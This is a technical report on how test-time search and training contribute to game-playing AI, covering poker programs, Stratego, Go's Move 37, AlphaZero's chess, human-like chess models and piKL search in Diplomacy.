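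In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days. It beat each of them individually and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand overall.

The published figures for its cost describe different things. Brown puts training at 3 million core hours, or about $100,000, which works out at a little over 3 cents per core hour. The figure of 1,200 processor cores refers to the machines used during play. If all of them had run day and night for the 20 days, they would have used 576,000 core hours, worth about $19,000 at the same price. That is nearly five core hours per hand, but still only about a fifth of the training cost. (The $200,000 often mentioned alongside the match was the professionals' prize money.)

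### Modicum, Pluribus and ReBeL

Libratus solved each subgame to the end of the hand, so it could start searching only when few possibilities remained. Later programs stop the search before the end of the hand. Modicum did this by considering several opponent strategies at each leaf. It beat Baby Tartanian8 by 6 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a much smaller win than Libratus's.

Pluribus used the same kind of depth-limited search in six-player poker. In June 2019 it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against a pool of 15 top professionals, five at a time, and won with more than 95% statistical confidence. Brown says it cost less than $150 to train, and it needed only 28 cores and no graphics processors to play. With six players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, so the evidence that Pluribus's strategy is good comes from its results.

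Training Libratus took over 600 times as much compute as training Pluribus. Search early in the hand is one reason a blueprint trained with less compute could be enough, since the program can correct more of the blueprint's mistakes during play. But the two programs played different games, and CFR algorithms improved between 2017 and 2019, so the ratio doesn't measure how much training the search replaced.

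ReBeL plays poker with a method closer to AlphaZero's, using search in both training and play. It learns a value network for public belief states by self-play, solving a depth-limited subgame whenever a player has to act and training the network on the results. ReBeL beat a top human player or players by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 69, which is close to Libratus's 147. Against Baby Tartanian8 it won by only 9, compared with 63 for Libratus. ReBeL's margin was larger than Libratus's in the first comparison and smaller in the second, so neither reliably shows which program is closer to equilibrium.

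Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, is small enough to compare ReBeL directly with programs that solve the whole game without a network. Brown made this comparison on four versions of the game with one or two dice. The table gives the exploitability of ReBeL and the other programs.

| Version | CFR on the whole game | ReBeL using CFR |
|---|---|---|
| One die, 4 faces | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| One die, 5 faces | 0.001 | 0.015 |
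| One die, 6 faces | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Two dice, 3 faces | 0.002 | 0.017 |

ReBeL gets close to equilibrium but is roughly ten times as exploitable as CFR run on the whole game. Its search relies on a learned value function, but its convergence theorem assumes a table with exact values for each belief state.

### The claim that search equals a 100,000-fold larger model

Brown is often credited with saying that a short search in poker improves play as much as making the model about 100,000 times larger. Neither the Libratus paper nor his thesis slides contain that number. In a later conversation, which The Transcript Desk published as *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he argues that the field still underestimates test-time compute and that a model's score should be plotted against the amount of test-time compute it uses.

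The Libratus experiments measured how much search lowers exploitability for a given blueprint. Calculating an exchange rate between search and blueprint size also requires knowing how fast exploitability falls as the blueprint grows, and the result is very sensitive to that rate. In the large two-round game, safe search reduced exploitability by a factor of 4.2. If each doubling of the blueprint's size cut exploitability by 8%, matching the search would take about 17 doublings, or a blueprint about 130,000 times larger. If each doubling cut it by 20%, the blueprint would need to be about 86 times larger.

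A figure near 100,000 is therefore possible if blueprints improve slowly with size. It can't come from a direct comparison at Libratus's scale, because a blueprint 100,000 times larger would take 300 billion core hours and cost about $10 billion to train if training compute grew in proportion to size. It could be estimated by fitting a curve to smaller blueprints and extending it, but the trend may not hold at larger sizes. The figure also depends on the blueprint grouping many hands together. Search treats each hand separately, so part of its benefit comes from restoring detail that the blueprint discarded to save memory and time.

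The poker claim is hard to compare with the exchange rate in Hex. Jones could measure the Hex rate from networks at many levels of training, but the poker claim compares a program with search to a hypothetical larger one without it.

### Stratego with and without search

The methods so far must track every private hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 such hands. Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements.

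DeepMind (2022) concluded that its Stratego program, DeepNash, couldn't use Monte Carlo tree search because the game tree was too large. It relied on training alone, with a method that steers self-play towards an equilibrium. DeepNash reached the top three on the Gravon platform, and Vincent de Boer, a former world champion quoted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), expected it to do very well at a world championship. Against people at the 2023 championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, but most of the top-ranked players who faced it beat it.

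That record comes from a rival team. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, present Ataraxos, a program that uses search. It beat Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other, because DeepMind told Sokota's team that DeepNash's code no longer works.

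Training Ataraxos took 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week and 4 for another four days, and cost under $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on one developer's recollection. Most of the saving comes from better training. Ataraxos needed about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash, and its custom simulator ran millions of moves a second. Its training starts with large updates and a strong penalty for straying from a simple random policy, then reduces both together. This damps the cycling shown in the rock-paper-scissors table.

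At test time, Ataraxos doesn't try to cover all possible arrangements. A separate network, trained on self-play games, guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces are. The program samples a set of such guesses, tries each legal move under them, and plays 1,000 lines in total to a depth of 40 moves, with its own move network choosing for both sides. Averaging the network's value estimates at the ends of these lines gives a value $q(a)$ for each move, on a scale from −1 to +1. The program then samples its move from

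$$y(a) \propto \left(e^{q(a)}\,p(a)^{0.02}\,r(a)^{0.002}\right)^{1/0.022}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the prior, and $r(a)$ is the probability under the random policy. This is the softmax form of regularized search, with a second, weaker anchor to random play. If two moves have the same probability under both policies, but one has a value 0.05 higher, that move is about ten times as likely as the other.

Sokota and colleagues rated the program with different parts of the search changed or removed.

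| Search used in play | H100 seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None, moves sampled from the network | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 lines, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 lines, 40 moves deep | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Same, with untrained guesses about hidden pieces | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Same as the full search, with a stronger anchor to the network (0.05) | 1.26 | 2160 |
| Same as the full search, with no anchor to the network | 1.26 | 1733 |

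The full search adds 123 Elo, which raises the expected score in an even match from 50% to 67%. It uses about 315 times as much computation as the network alone, so each doubling adds about 15 Elo, compared with the 128 derived from Jones's results in Hex. Part of the difference may come from the rating scale, since the randomness of good Stratego play compresses differences in Elo. The search also makes only one improvement step, equivalent to a single training update for the current position, which Sokota and colleagues say limits how much extra computation can add.

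Removing the anchor to the network lowers the program's rating by 485 Elo and leaves it far weaker than it was without any search. Only the weak anchor to random play remains, so a lead of 0.05 in value multiplies a move's odds by about 70 billion, and the search in practice picks the highest-valued move. Sokota and colleagues explain that such a search exploits quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share. In the simulated lines, the opponent plays as the network would, just as the second player in rock-paper-scissors assumed a first player who chose rock slightly too often. The best reply to that opponent can be a poor move against anyone else. The full search's values have the same flaw, but its anchor to the network keeps small apparent gains from deciding the move.

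In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, the program first played people without search because its belief network wasn't ready. It won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, including one against Niemeijer with 26 wins, 3 draws and 21 losses. The network had therefore reached the level of the best players without search. With search, it beat Niemeijer by 31 wins, 5 draws and 14 losses. Counting draws as half, its score against him rose from 55% to 67%. Fifty games are too few to measure a gain of that size precisely, and Niemeijer had already had one series to study the program's style.

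Results were similar in the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, where the network alone beat the previous best program by 0.152 points per deal and search raised the margin to 0.199.

### Where the network does more or less of the work

Search made a larger difference in Legends of Code and Magic, a collectible card game designed for AI competitions. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested a program against an earlier champion, ByteRL. The program won 26.8% of games when it always played its network's most likely action. With search added, and no knowledge of the opponent's deck, it won 51.35% of 10,000 games, a gain of about 180 points by the Elo formula. The search is called "unsound" because it isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Some of the gap might close if the program without search sampled its actions from the network, since always playing the most likely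 action discards whatever the network had learned about mixing them.

A program that uses no search has reached superhuman level in Generals.io, an online strategy game. Each player sees only the area around their own territory and has to find and capture the other's base, called the general. Both players move simultaneously, every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network with PPO for seven days on four GPUs. The network played against its current version, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. An entropy bonus discouraged it from settling too early on a few predictable strategies.

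The finished program ran on a laptop and picked its actions directly from the network. It was first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Against the two strongest human players, its records were 189–67 and 32–18.

This network seems to do internally part of what Ataraxos computes with its belief network and search. Straka and colleagues found one component whose attention followed the likely position of the enemy general. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, the component focused on the 3×3 block containing the general 32% of the time, and on that block or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. They haven't shown that the network uses this information to choose its moves.

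They also got a stronger player by averaging the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. After the early stage of training, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo stronger than the latest one, and it was still 32 Elo stronger near the end. They suggest that the averaged network retains responses to opponents that the latest network no longer faces. CFR averages strategies for a related reason, but averaging weights is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

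The half-second turns leave little time for search on a laptop, because even the smallest search in the Stratego table took a quarter of a second on an H100. Straka and colleagues didn't test whether search would make their program stronger. They measured its strength against people and other programs but didn't measure its exploitability. The best human player won about a quarter of their games against it.

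## Strategies that search brought to light

Programs that search have surprised the world's best players, but training can also produce surprising strategies without search. OpenAI Five, a 2018 program that played the video game Dota 2 without tree search, gave early gold to supporting characters that human teams usually left poor. In programs like AlphaZero, it is hard to tell whether a strategy came from search or training, because the network learns from earlier searches.

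A fair test of whether search found a move compares the move's probability before and after search, using the network that played it. The test then checks whether a later network plays the move without searching. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.001 and ends up with most of the visits. Test-time search found that move, and if a later network gives it a probability of 0.4 without searching, that network has learned it through training. If the original prior was already 0.4, search only confirmed the network's existing preference. Judging whether the move is good takes a separate evaluation of it and its alternatives.

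### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. The shape is common, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, further from the edge than usual. A participant in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recounts that the commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming someone had relayed the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move.

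After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". This estimate presumably came from the policy network that AlphaGo's developers had trained on human games. It doesn't measure the move's quality or the probability that AlphaGo would play it after searching. But AlphaGo's search took its priors from a network of this kind, so the prior for move 37 was probably close to 0.0001. A policy that always plays a move with that prior has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the prior distribution.

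By this estimate, search did change AlphaGo's choice of move in 2016. AlphaGo ran on 48 of Google's specialised processors, with two hours per player, which gave search enough computation to overcome the low prior from the policy network. Search also needed value estimates that favored the positions after the move, and those came from training. Silver and colleagues explain that this version's value network learned from the results of fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, over several rounds.

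Later networks need much less search to find Move 37. In *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer reports that a recent network gives the move about 25% with no search. That is 2,500 times the 2016 figure, and a program that always plays the move would diverge from this prior by only 1.4 nats. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that an earlier KataGo would have made one more exchange first and then played the same move. Search still contributed to the 25%, because KataGo's network trained on the results of earlier searches.

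The developer doubts that the move was mainly a matter of deep calculation. There are no critical tactics around it, and the likely continuations are easy to see. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will help over the next 50 to 100 moves, which the developer thinks even programs can't settle by brute force. On this account, many unusual moves come from modern networks themselves, and search mostly eliminates the ones that fail tactically. The popular view is that search produces the unusual moves. The developer considers Go programs weakest in long, sharp tactical lines, where professionals still occasionally outcalculate them.

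People disagree about how much the move mattered. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. According to KataGo's developer, modern programs' evaluations hardly change across the move and the two or three that follow. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves about as good.

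Both accounts could be true, since a stone can prove useful even if another move would also have won the game. But whether a move is decisive depends on its alternatives, and only the engine analysis compares them. That analysis is moderate evidence that move 37 was one of several good moves, since the developer gives no exact evaluations and KataGo makes mistakes too.

### How rare is a 1 in 10,000 move?

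Move 37 is famous because it surprised people and AlphaGo won, so it is a poor guide to how often search finds something new. The 1 in 10,000 figure also makes the move sound rarer than it was.

A Go position has about 250 legal moves. If nearly all of them had a probability of 1 in 10,000, together they would account for up to 2.5% of human choices, or almost two moves over the 75 or so turns that each player has in a game. The true number is lower because many legal moves are absurd and have a far lower probability. Still, a player is much more likely to play some move with this probability than one particular move chosen in advance. Google also gave a figure of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. A low probability under a network that predicts human moves therefore doesn't distinguish a program's moves from a person's.

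To find out how often search produces surprising good moves, a researcher would have to choose the positions before looking at the results, so that surprising blunders were counted too. For each position, they would record the prior, the move chosen after search and an independent evaluation.

### A small test on one Go shape

An online discussion from August 2020 comes close to this on a small scale. In *Interesting top policy move*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, showed a position where the program's favorite move was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones one space apart. The surprising move again came from the network, which without search gave the wedge 43% and its second choice only 16%, though the exact percentages depend on how the program rotates or reflects the board.

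The idea was unusual but not entirely new to people. Two readers guessed the move. One, a British 4-dan amateur who posts as Uberdude, wrote that Go programs had already made him more likely to consider it. The other pointed to a related idea in a game from 1767, though Uberdude thought that move had a different purpose. Uberdude also remembered a professional playing a similar wedge in 1984.

Uberdude then searched a database of professional games and found 18 examples of the shape. His rule was that the wedge works when the player has a stone on each side and doesn't mind which of them the opponent's reply weakens. He applied this rule to each position before checking it with KataGo. The table gives the first four positions he described.

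| Game | His prediction | Wedge's prior | Verdict after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rin against Yamabe, 1976 | Bad | 0.3% | 1 point of win rate worse |
| Liu against Kono, 2002 | Good | 17%, the highest | Best, still so at 30,000 simulations |
| Fujisawa against Hashimoto | Good | Not the highest (another move had 23%) | Best after a few simulations |
| Kitani against Iwamoto, 1951 | Bad | About 0 | 13 points of win rate worse |

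In the two games where KataGo preferred the wedge, the professionals had played something else. Fujisawa's move lowered Fujisawa's win rate by 3 points. The wedge was already the network's first choice in one of these games, and search came to prefer it in the other after only a few simulations. In the Rin game, the wedge had a prior of 0.3% but was almost as good as the alternatives, so a low prior does not always mean a move is bad.

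All four predictions matched KataGo's evaluation. Four positions is a very small sample, and they all involve a shape that someone had already singled out as interesting. But they include cases where the unusual move was bad, which collections of famous moves leave out.

### Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned and dropped

AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence of novelty, because Silver and colleagues tracked its play throughout training, including when five standard human corner sequences, called joseki, first appeared in its self-play games. After 10 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was a weak move. After 47 hours, it was the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Professionals often play this sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later replaced it with a previously unknown variation.

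The evidence that the new variation was better is indirect. The program's 100–0 win over the version that played Lee depended on all of its play, not only its corner sequences. A direct test would have the same program play many games from the end of each sequence and compare the results.

A program can also drop a sequence without finding anything wrong with it. In the earlier softmax model of training, with $\lambda = 0.044$, if a move's value is higher by 0.01, its odds grow by a factor of 1.26 per round, or about 94 over 20 rounds. A tiny but lasting advantage or evaluation error is therefore enough to make one sequence replace another almost completely.

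The recorded frequencies combine the effects of search and training, because the network kept learning from its own searches. Ladders, long forced captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. This is probably because a ladder captures stones only after many correct moves in a row, and a search with poor priors rarely follows one line that far.

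Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program's creative moves "echoed and surpassed" techniques from AlphaGo's games against Lee and the Chinese champion Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero had never seen human games, so if the same ideas reappeared, they were probably not quirks of one network. But the two programs used similar methods, and the announcement doesn't list the moves.

### What people learned from Go programs

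KataGo's developer says in *What was so great about Move 37* that the popularity of many corner sequences has changed a lot since 2016. When AlphaGo Master won its 60 online games against professionals, many opponents were far behind by the end of the opening, by programs' evaluations. The developer doubts this would happen as often today. But small opening advantages matter less between people, because their later mistakes are larger. The developer therefore thinks the main benefit has been fast and consistent feedback on mistakes. Another participant observes that average amateurs gave up certain variations because they heard the moves were bad, without understanding why.

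In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 with the moves a strong program would have chosen. The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and new moves became more closely associated with high quality.

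This study covers so many ordinary moves that it avoids the problem of relying on famous examples. Its weakness is that a program grades the moves. If professionals imitate similar programs, their scores will rise even where the programs share a mistake. The study also can't separate the influence of search from that of training, since players learn from the finished analysis.

### AlphaZero's chess

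In *Game Changer* (2019), the chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe how AlphaZero often gave up a pawn or a piece, with no quick way to win it back, in return for active pieces and lasting pressure on the enemy king. Human players had long made sacrifices like these, so the style was new mainly for a chess engine. The former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote in 2018 that the program's dynamic style resembled his own.

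AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices probably came from its value network. The Stockfish of 2017 used a hand-written evaluation that counted material, so a long-term sacrifice looked bad unless the search went deep enough to see the reward. AlphaZero's network learned from game results and could rate the position after the sacrifice highly without seeing how the attack would end. Search then had to check that the opponent had no refutation. AlphaZero went unbeaten in its match against Stockfish, so the style worked well overall, but each sacrifice wasn't necessarily the best move.

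Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that people might not know. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play its search chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn from examples of it and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

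The study then tested the results on four leading grandmasters. Each player tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better the second time. Some of AlphaZero's knowledge therefore seems teachable, although with four players it is hard to rule out that practice alone explains the improvement. The study also counted AlphaZero's choice as the right answer, so the gains measure how much better the players became at predicting AlphaZero's choices.

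A single AlphaZero player also misses good ideas. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues trained a group of AlphaZero players with a reward for playing differently from one another. The group solved twice as many difficult chess puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. Different players were better in different openings, and choosing the right one for each gained about 50 Elo, which raises the expected score in an even match from 50% to 57%.

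A group has an advantage just because it gets several attempts. But the result also suggests that one network's priors and values limit its search to a fairly narrow range of strategies, so running more simulations with the same network may help less than searching with different priors and values.

### Bet sizes in poker

Libratus became known for bets that people seldom make, including some much larger than the pot, but not all of these sizes came from search. Brown and Sandholm took most of the sizes in the blueprint from those that earlier top programs had used most often in an annual computer competition. An optimisation algorithm chose certain sizes for the early part of a hand. Other odd amounts came from random changes of up to 8% that Libratus made to its own bets, so they were not discoveries. Solving the game determined which hands to bet with and how often to use each available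 size.

One experiment indicates that almost all of Libratus's lead over Baby Tartanian8 came from playing familiar bet sizes better, rather than from using unfamiliar ones. Brown and Sandholm had Libratus use only bet sizes that its opponent's own strategy included, and it won by 59 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 28. With its full method it won by 63, which is too close to tell the two results apart, even though Baby Tartanian8 had to round any unfamiliar bet to a size in its strategy. The professionals may have had more trouble with unusual sizes, but the match against them included no version of Libratus that used only common ones.

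Pluribus is a clearer case of a program disagreeing with human advice, though more about when to bet than how much. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019) reports that Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A player makes a donk bet by calling at the end of one betting round and then betting first in the next, which many players considered a mistake. Pluribus agreed with the experts about limping (just calling instead of raising or folding at the start of a hand), which self-play led it to give up from nearly every seat. Pluribus beat professionals while making frequent donk bets, but measuring what those bets contributed would require solving the same game with and without them.

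## Search held close to human play

Records of human games offer another way to measure how much search changes an agent's play. Adding search to a network trained to predict people's moves can make its choices more or less like theirs. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of positions in which the agent's top choice is the move the person played. Even a perfect model would score well below 100% because, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out, the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

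### Two opposite results in chess

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested chess engines on games from the website Lichess, leaving out openings and moves made in time trouble. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves. Reducing its search depth made it weaker but did not make it match human moves more often. For players rated about 1900, it matched 41% of moves when it searched 15 turns deep and 35% when it searched 5 turns deep.

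The study then trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games by players in a different 100-point rating band, and the bands together covered ratings from 1100 to 1999. Without search, the Maia networks reached 51% to 53% accuracy, and each did best on players rated close to those it had trained on. Adding a tree search of ten simulations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no further difference. Maia therefore uses the network's most likely move as its prediction, without search.

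Jacob, Wu and colleagues got the opposite result with the same Maia networks in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). They ran 50 simulations per move and varied the exploration constant $c$, which controls how strongly AlphaZero's selection formula keeps the search close to the prior. They did the same in Go with a network trained on professional games. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is about $c/7$ at 50 simulations, by their version of Grill and colleagues' formula. The table gives the accuracy of the search and its win rate against the same network without search, counting draws as half a win.

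| $c$ | $\lambda$ | Accuracy, chess (1900 rating) | Win rate, chess | Accuracy, Go | Win rate, Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

Lowering $c$ to 2 loosens the tie to human play and makes the agent both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Lowering it further makes the agent stronger still, but less human-like. By the Elo formula, the chess agent is about 345 points stronger than the network without search at $c = 2$ and about 490 points stronger at $c = 0.5$. The most human-like setting is therefore about 145 points weaker than $c = 0.5$ in chess, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 230 points in Go. These figures apply only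 to play against one fairly weak opponent.

The accuracy gains are small, at most 1.1 points in chess, but the standard error is only about 0.1. The search also improved the predicted probabilities of all the moves, not just the top choice. Programs trained by self-play are much further from human play. Three KataGo networks matched only about 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

Jacob and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier result to that work's use of a standard engine's search settings. The exploration constant may not fully explain the conflict, since a search of only ten simulations gives the prior even more weight than a search of 50. The value assumed for unvisited moves may also contribute. Jacob and colleagues set it to the average value of the moves already visited.

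### Strong players are easier to match with search

The benefit of search depends on whose moves the agent predicts. For players rated about 1100, the best setting raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.5 points at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900. The weakest anchor in the table lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for 1100-rated players but by only 0.8 for 1900-rated players. The gain at 1900 also grew with the players' thinking time, from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2.2 in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move.

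A plausible reason is that stronger players calculate more. A network without search may favour a natural-looking move that loses a piece two turns later, which a strong player would avoid. A short search corrects such mistakes, so the agent plays more like a strong player. Weaker players often make these mistakes, so correcting them makes the agent play less like a weaker player. With a longer search and a weak anchor, the agent also chooses moves based on small differences in value that even strong players miss.

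Evidence from a simpler game also suggests that experts search. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) draws on an earlier study of a four-in-a-row game, in which a heuristic search averaging about 636 iterations modelled expert players well.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that searches more when a person would think longer. Allie is a transformer trained on 91 million blitz games from Lichess to predict the next move, the game's result and the number of seconds a person would spend on the move. It runs a number of simulations proportional to that predicted time, with an average of 50. The search's prior and value estimates both come from human games, not from an engine.

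Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues wanted it to match each opponent's level, so they calculated its performance rating against players in different rating ranges.

| Version | Average gap from opponents' rating | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| 50 simulations on every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
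| Simulations scaled to predicted thinking time | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the strongest players, adaptive search raised Allie's rating by 392 points, while its overall accuracy at predicting human moves rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Search improved accuracy only for players rated 2300 and above. Accuracy barely reflects the gain in strength because the network finds most of a strong player's moves without search, and a few serious mistakes can decide the game.

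Scaling the search to thinking time also made better use of compute, adding 210 points over a fixed search with the same average number of simulations. If each doubling of search added about 100 points here, as it did for the chess network at the start of the report, a fixed search would need roughly four times as many simulations to match that strength. The extra strength was less desirable against beginners, where Allie played almost 100 points above its opponents.

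*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) extends the comparison to the top of the rating scale. Stockfish scores the 16 moves to which Maia-3, a network trained on human games, assigns the highest probability. A small second network then uses those scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. It learns from human moves how much weight to give the scores, so a move that Stockfish scores highly gains probability only if people tend to find such moves.

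This reduced the prediction error (the average negative log-probability of the human's move) by 22% for players rated above 3000, 12% at 2900–3000, 4% at 2800–2900, and under 1% below 2800. The small reduction below 2800 doesn't show that search is useless there, because Carlson had Stockfish scores for few of those positions. In blitz games above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson compared versions trained on the same data with and without the engine scores, and attributes the improvement above 2800 to the scores.

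The result above 3000 comes from only 105 players, and accounts that use engines are common at that level. Carlson excluded known bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged, which made up at least 76% of the unfiltered data for this group. Any remaining engine users would make Stockfish look like a better model of human thought than it is.

### A penalty that doesn't fade

For games where players move at the same time, Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL. Unlike AlphaZero's built-in anchor, which weakens as the search grows, piKL writes a fixed penalty into each player's goal. Player $i$ chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximize

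$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i,\tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected reward when the others follow the policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $\tau_i$ is the anchor, a policy learned from human games. At $\lambda_i = 0$ there is no penalty, and the player maximizes only expected reward. As $\lambda_i$ goes to infinity, the player's policy approaches the anchor.

Suppose people choose action X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and Y earns 0.1 more on average. With the other players' policies fixed, the best policy is proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$, the softmax form from earlier. It plays Y about 11% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, 23% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and over 99.9% at $\lambda = 0.01$. The policy therefore departs far from human habits only where the gain is large compared with $\lambda$.

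piKL finds policies for all the players together using a modified version of hedge, a regret-minimization method. In each iteration, an action's probability depends on how much it would have earned so far and on its probability under the anchor. The weight on the anchor grows with the number of iterations, so a longer search doesn't erase the anchor's influence. The final policy is the average of the policies from all iterations.

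Jacob and colleagues prove two limits on this average. Its KL divergence from the anchor is at most about $D/\lambda$ after many iterations, where $D$ is an upper bound on the rewards. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither player can gain more than $\lambda \ln(1/\tau_{\min})$ by deviating, where $\tau_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the anchor gives any action. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the second limit is 0.009 at $\lambda = 0.001$ and 0.92 at $\lambda = 0.1$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average is therefore close to equilibrium at $\lambda = 0.001$, but the limit guarantees almost nothing at $\lambda = 0.1$.

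### Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, and winning is hard without such help. In the no-press version used here, players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their orders.

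On each turn, the search considered up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, taken from the human-trained policy. A value network estimated the result of each combination, and piKL ran for 512 iterations. The next table gives the agent's average share of the points, where an equal share is 14.3%. In the first test, the agent played against six copies of the human-trained policy. In the second, the seven players in each game came at random from a pool of eight agents, including the one being tested.

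| $\lambda$ | Against six human-trained policies | In the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 46.5% | 31.7% |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the human-trained policy and was clearly stronger than it. But matching the policy's accuracy lowered the agent's score in the mixed pool to about half that of the version without a penalty.

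The best-scoring agent had a small penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$, and was about 6% more accurate than the versions without a penalty. It leads by 6 points against the human-trained policies, with a standard error of about 2.4, but by only about 1 point in the mixed pool. Since Jacob and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$, some of the lead may be luck. The safer conclusion is that a small penalty does not weaken the agent and makes it play more like a human. In chess and Go, by contrast, each reduction in the penalty made the agent stronger.

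### Why the anchor matters more with partners

Whether a program needs data about human play depends on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, so a program can learn one without that data. But games that reward cooperation often have several equilibria, and a strategy that works in one can fail in another.

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both steer left or both steer right, and crash otherwise. A program that practises with copies of itself might settle on steering left. If its search assumes that the other driver follows the same policy, it gives left the highest possible score and right the lowest. These scores are correct for the assumed partner, so running more simulations will not change them, but the program will crash if it steers left among people who steer right.

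The Diplomacy agent DORA learned without human data and became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but it played poorly with agents other than itself in the full seven-player game, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. Starting from human data isn't enough to prevent this kind of problem. Jacob and colleagues recount that cooperation broke down in an earlier agent that first imitated people and then continued with reinforcement learning.

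A human anchor keeps the agent's orders understandable to other players. Because piKL applies the penalty to every player in the search, the anchor also makes the agent's predictions about the others more realistic. Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta presented in 2022, used piKL to plan its moves and a language model to negotiate in writing. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This result depended on the whole system, including the negotiation, so it doesn't measure how much the anchor contributed.

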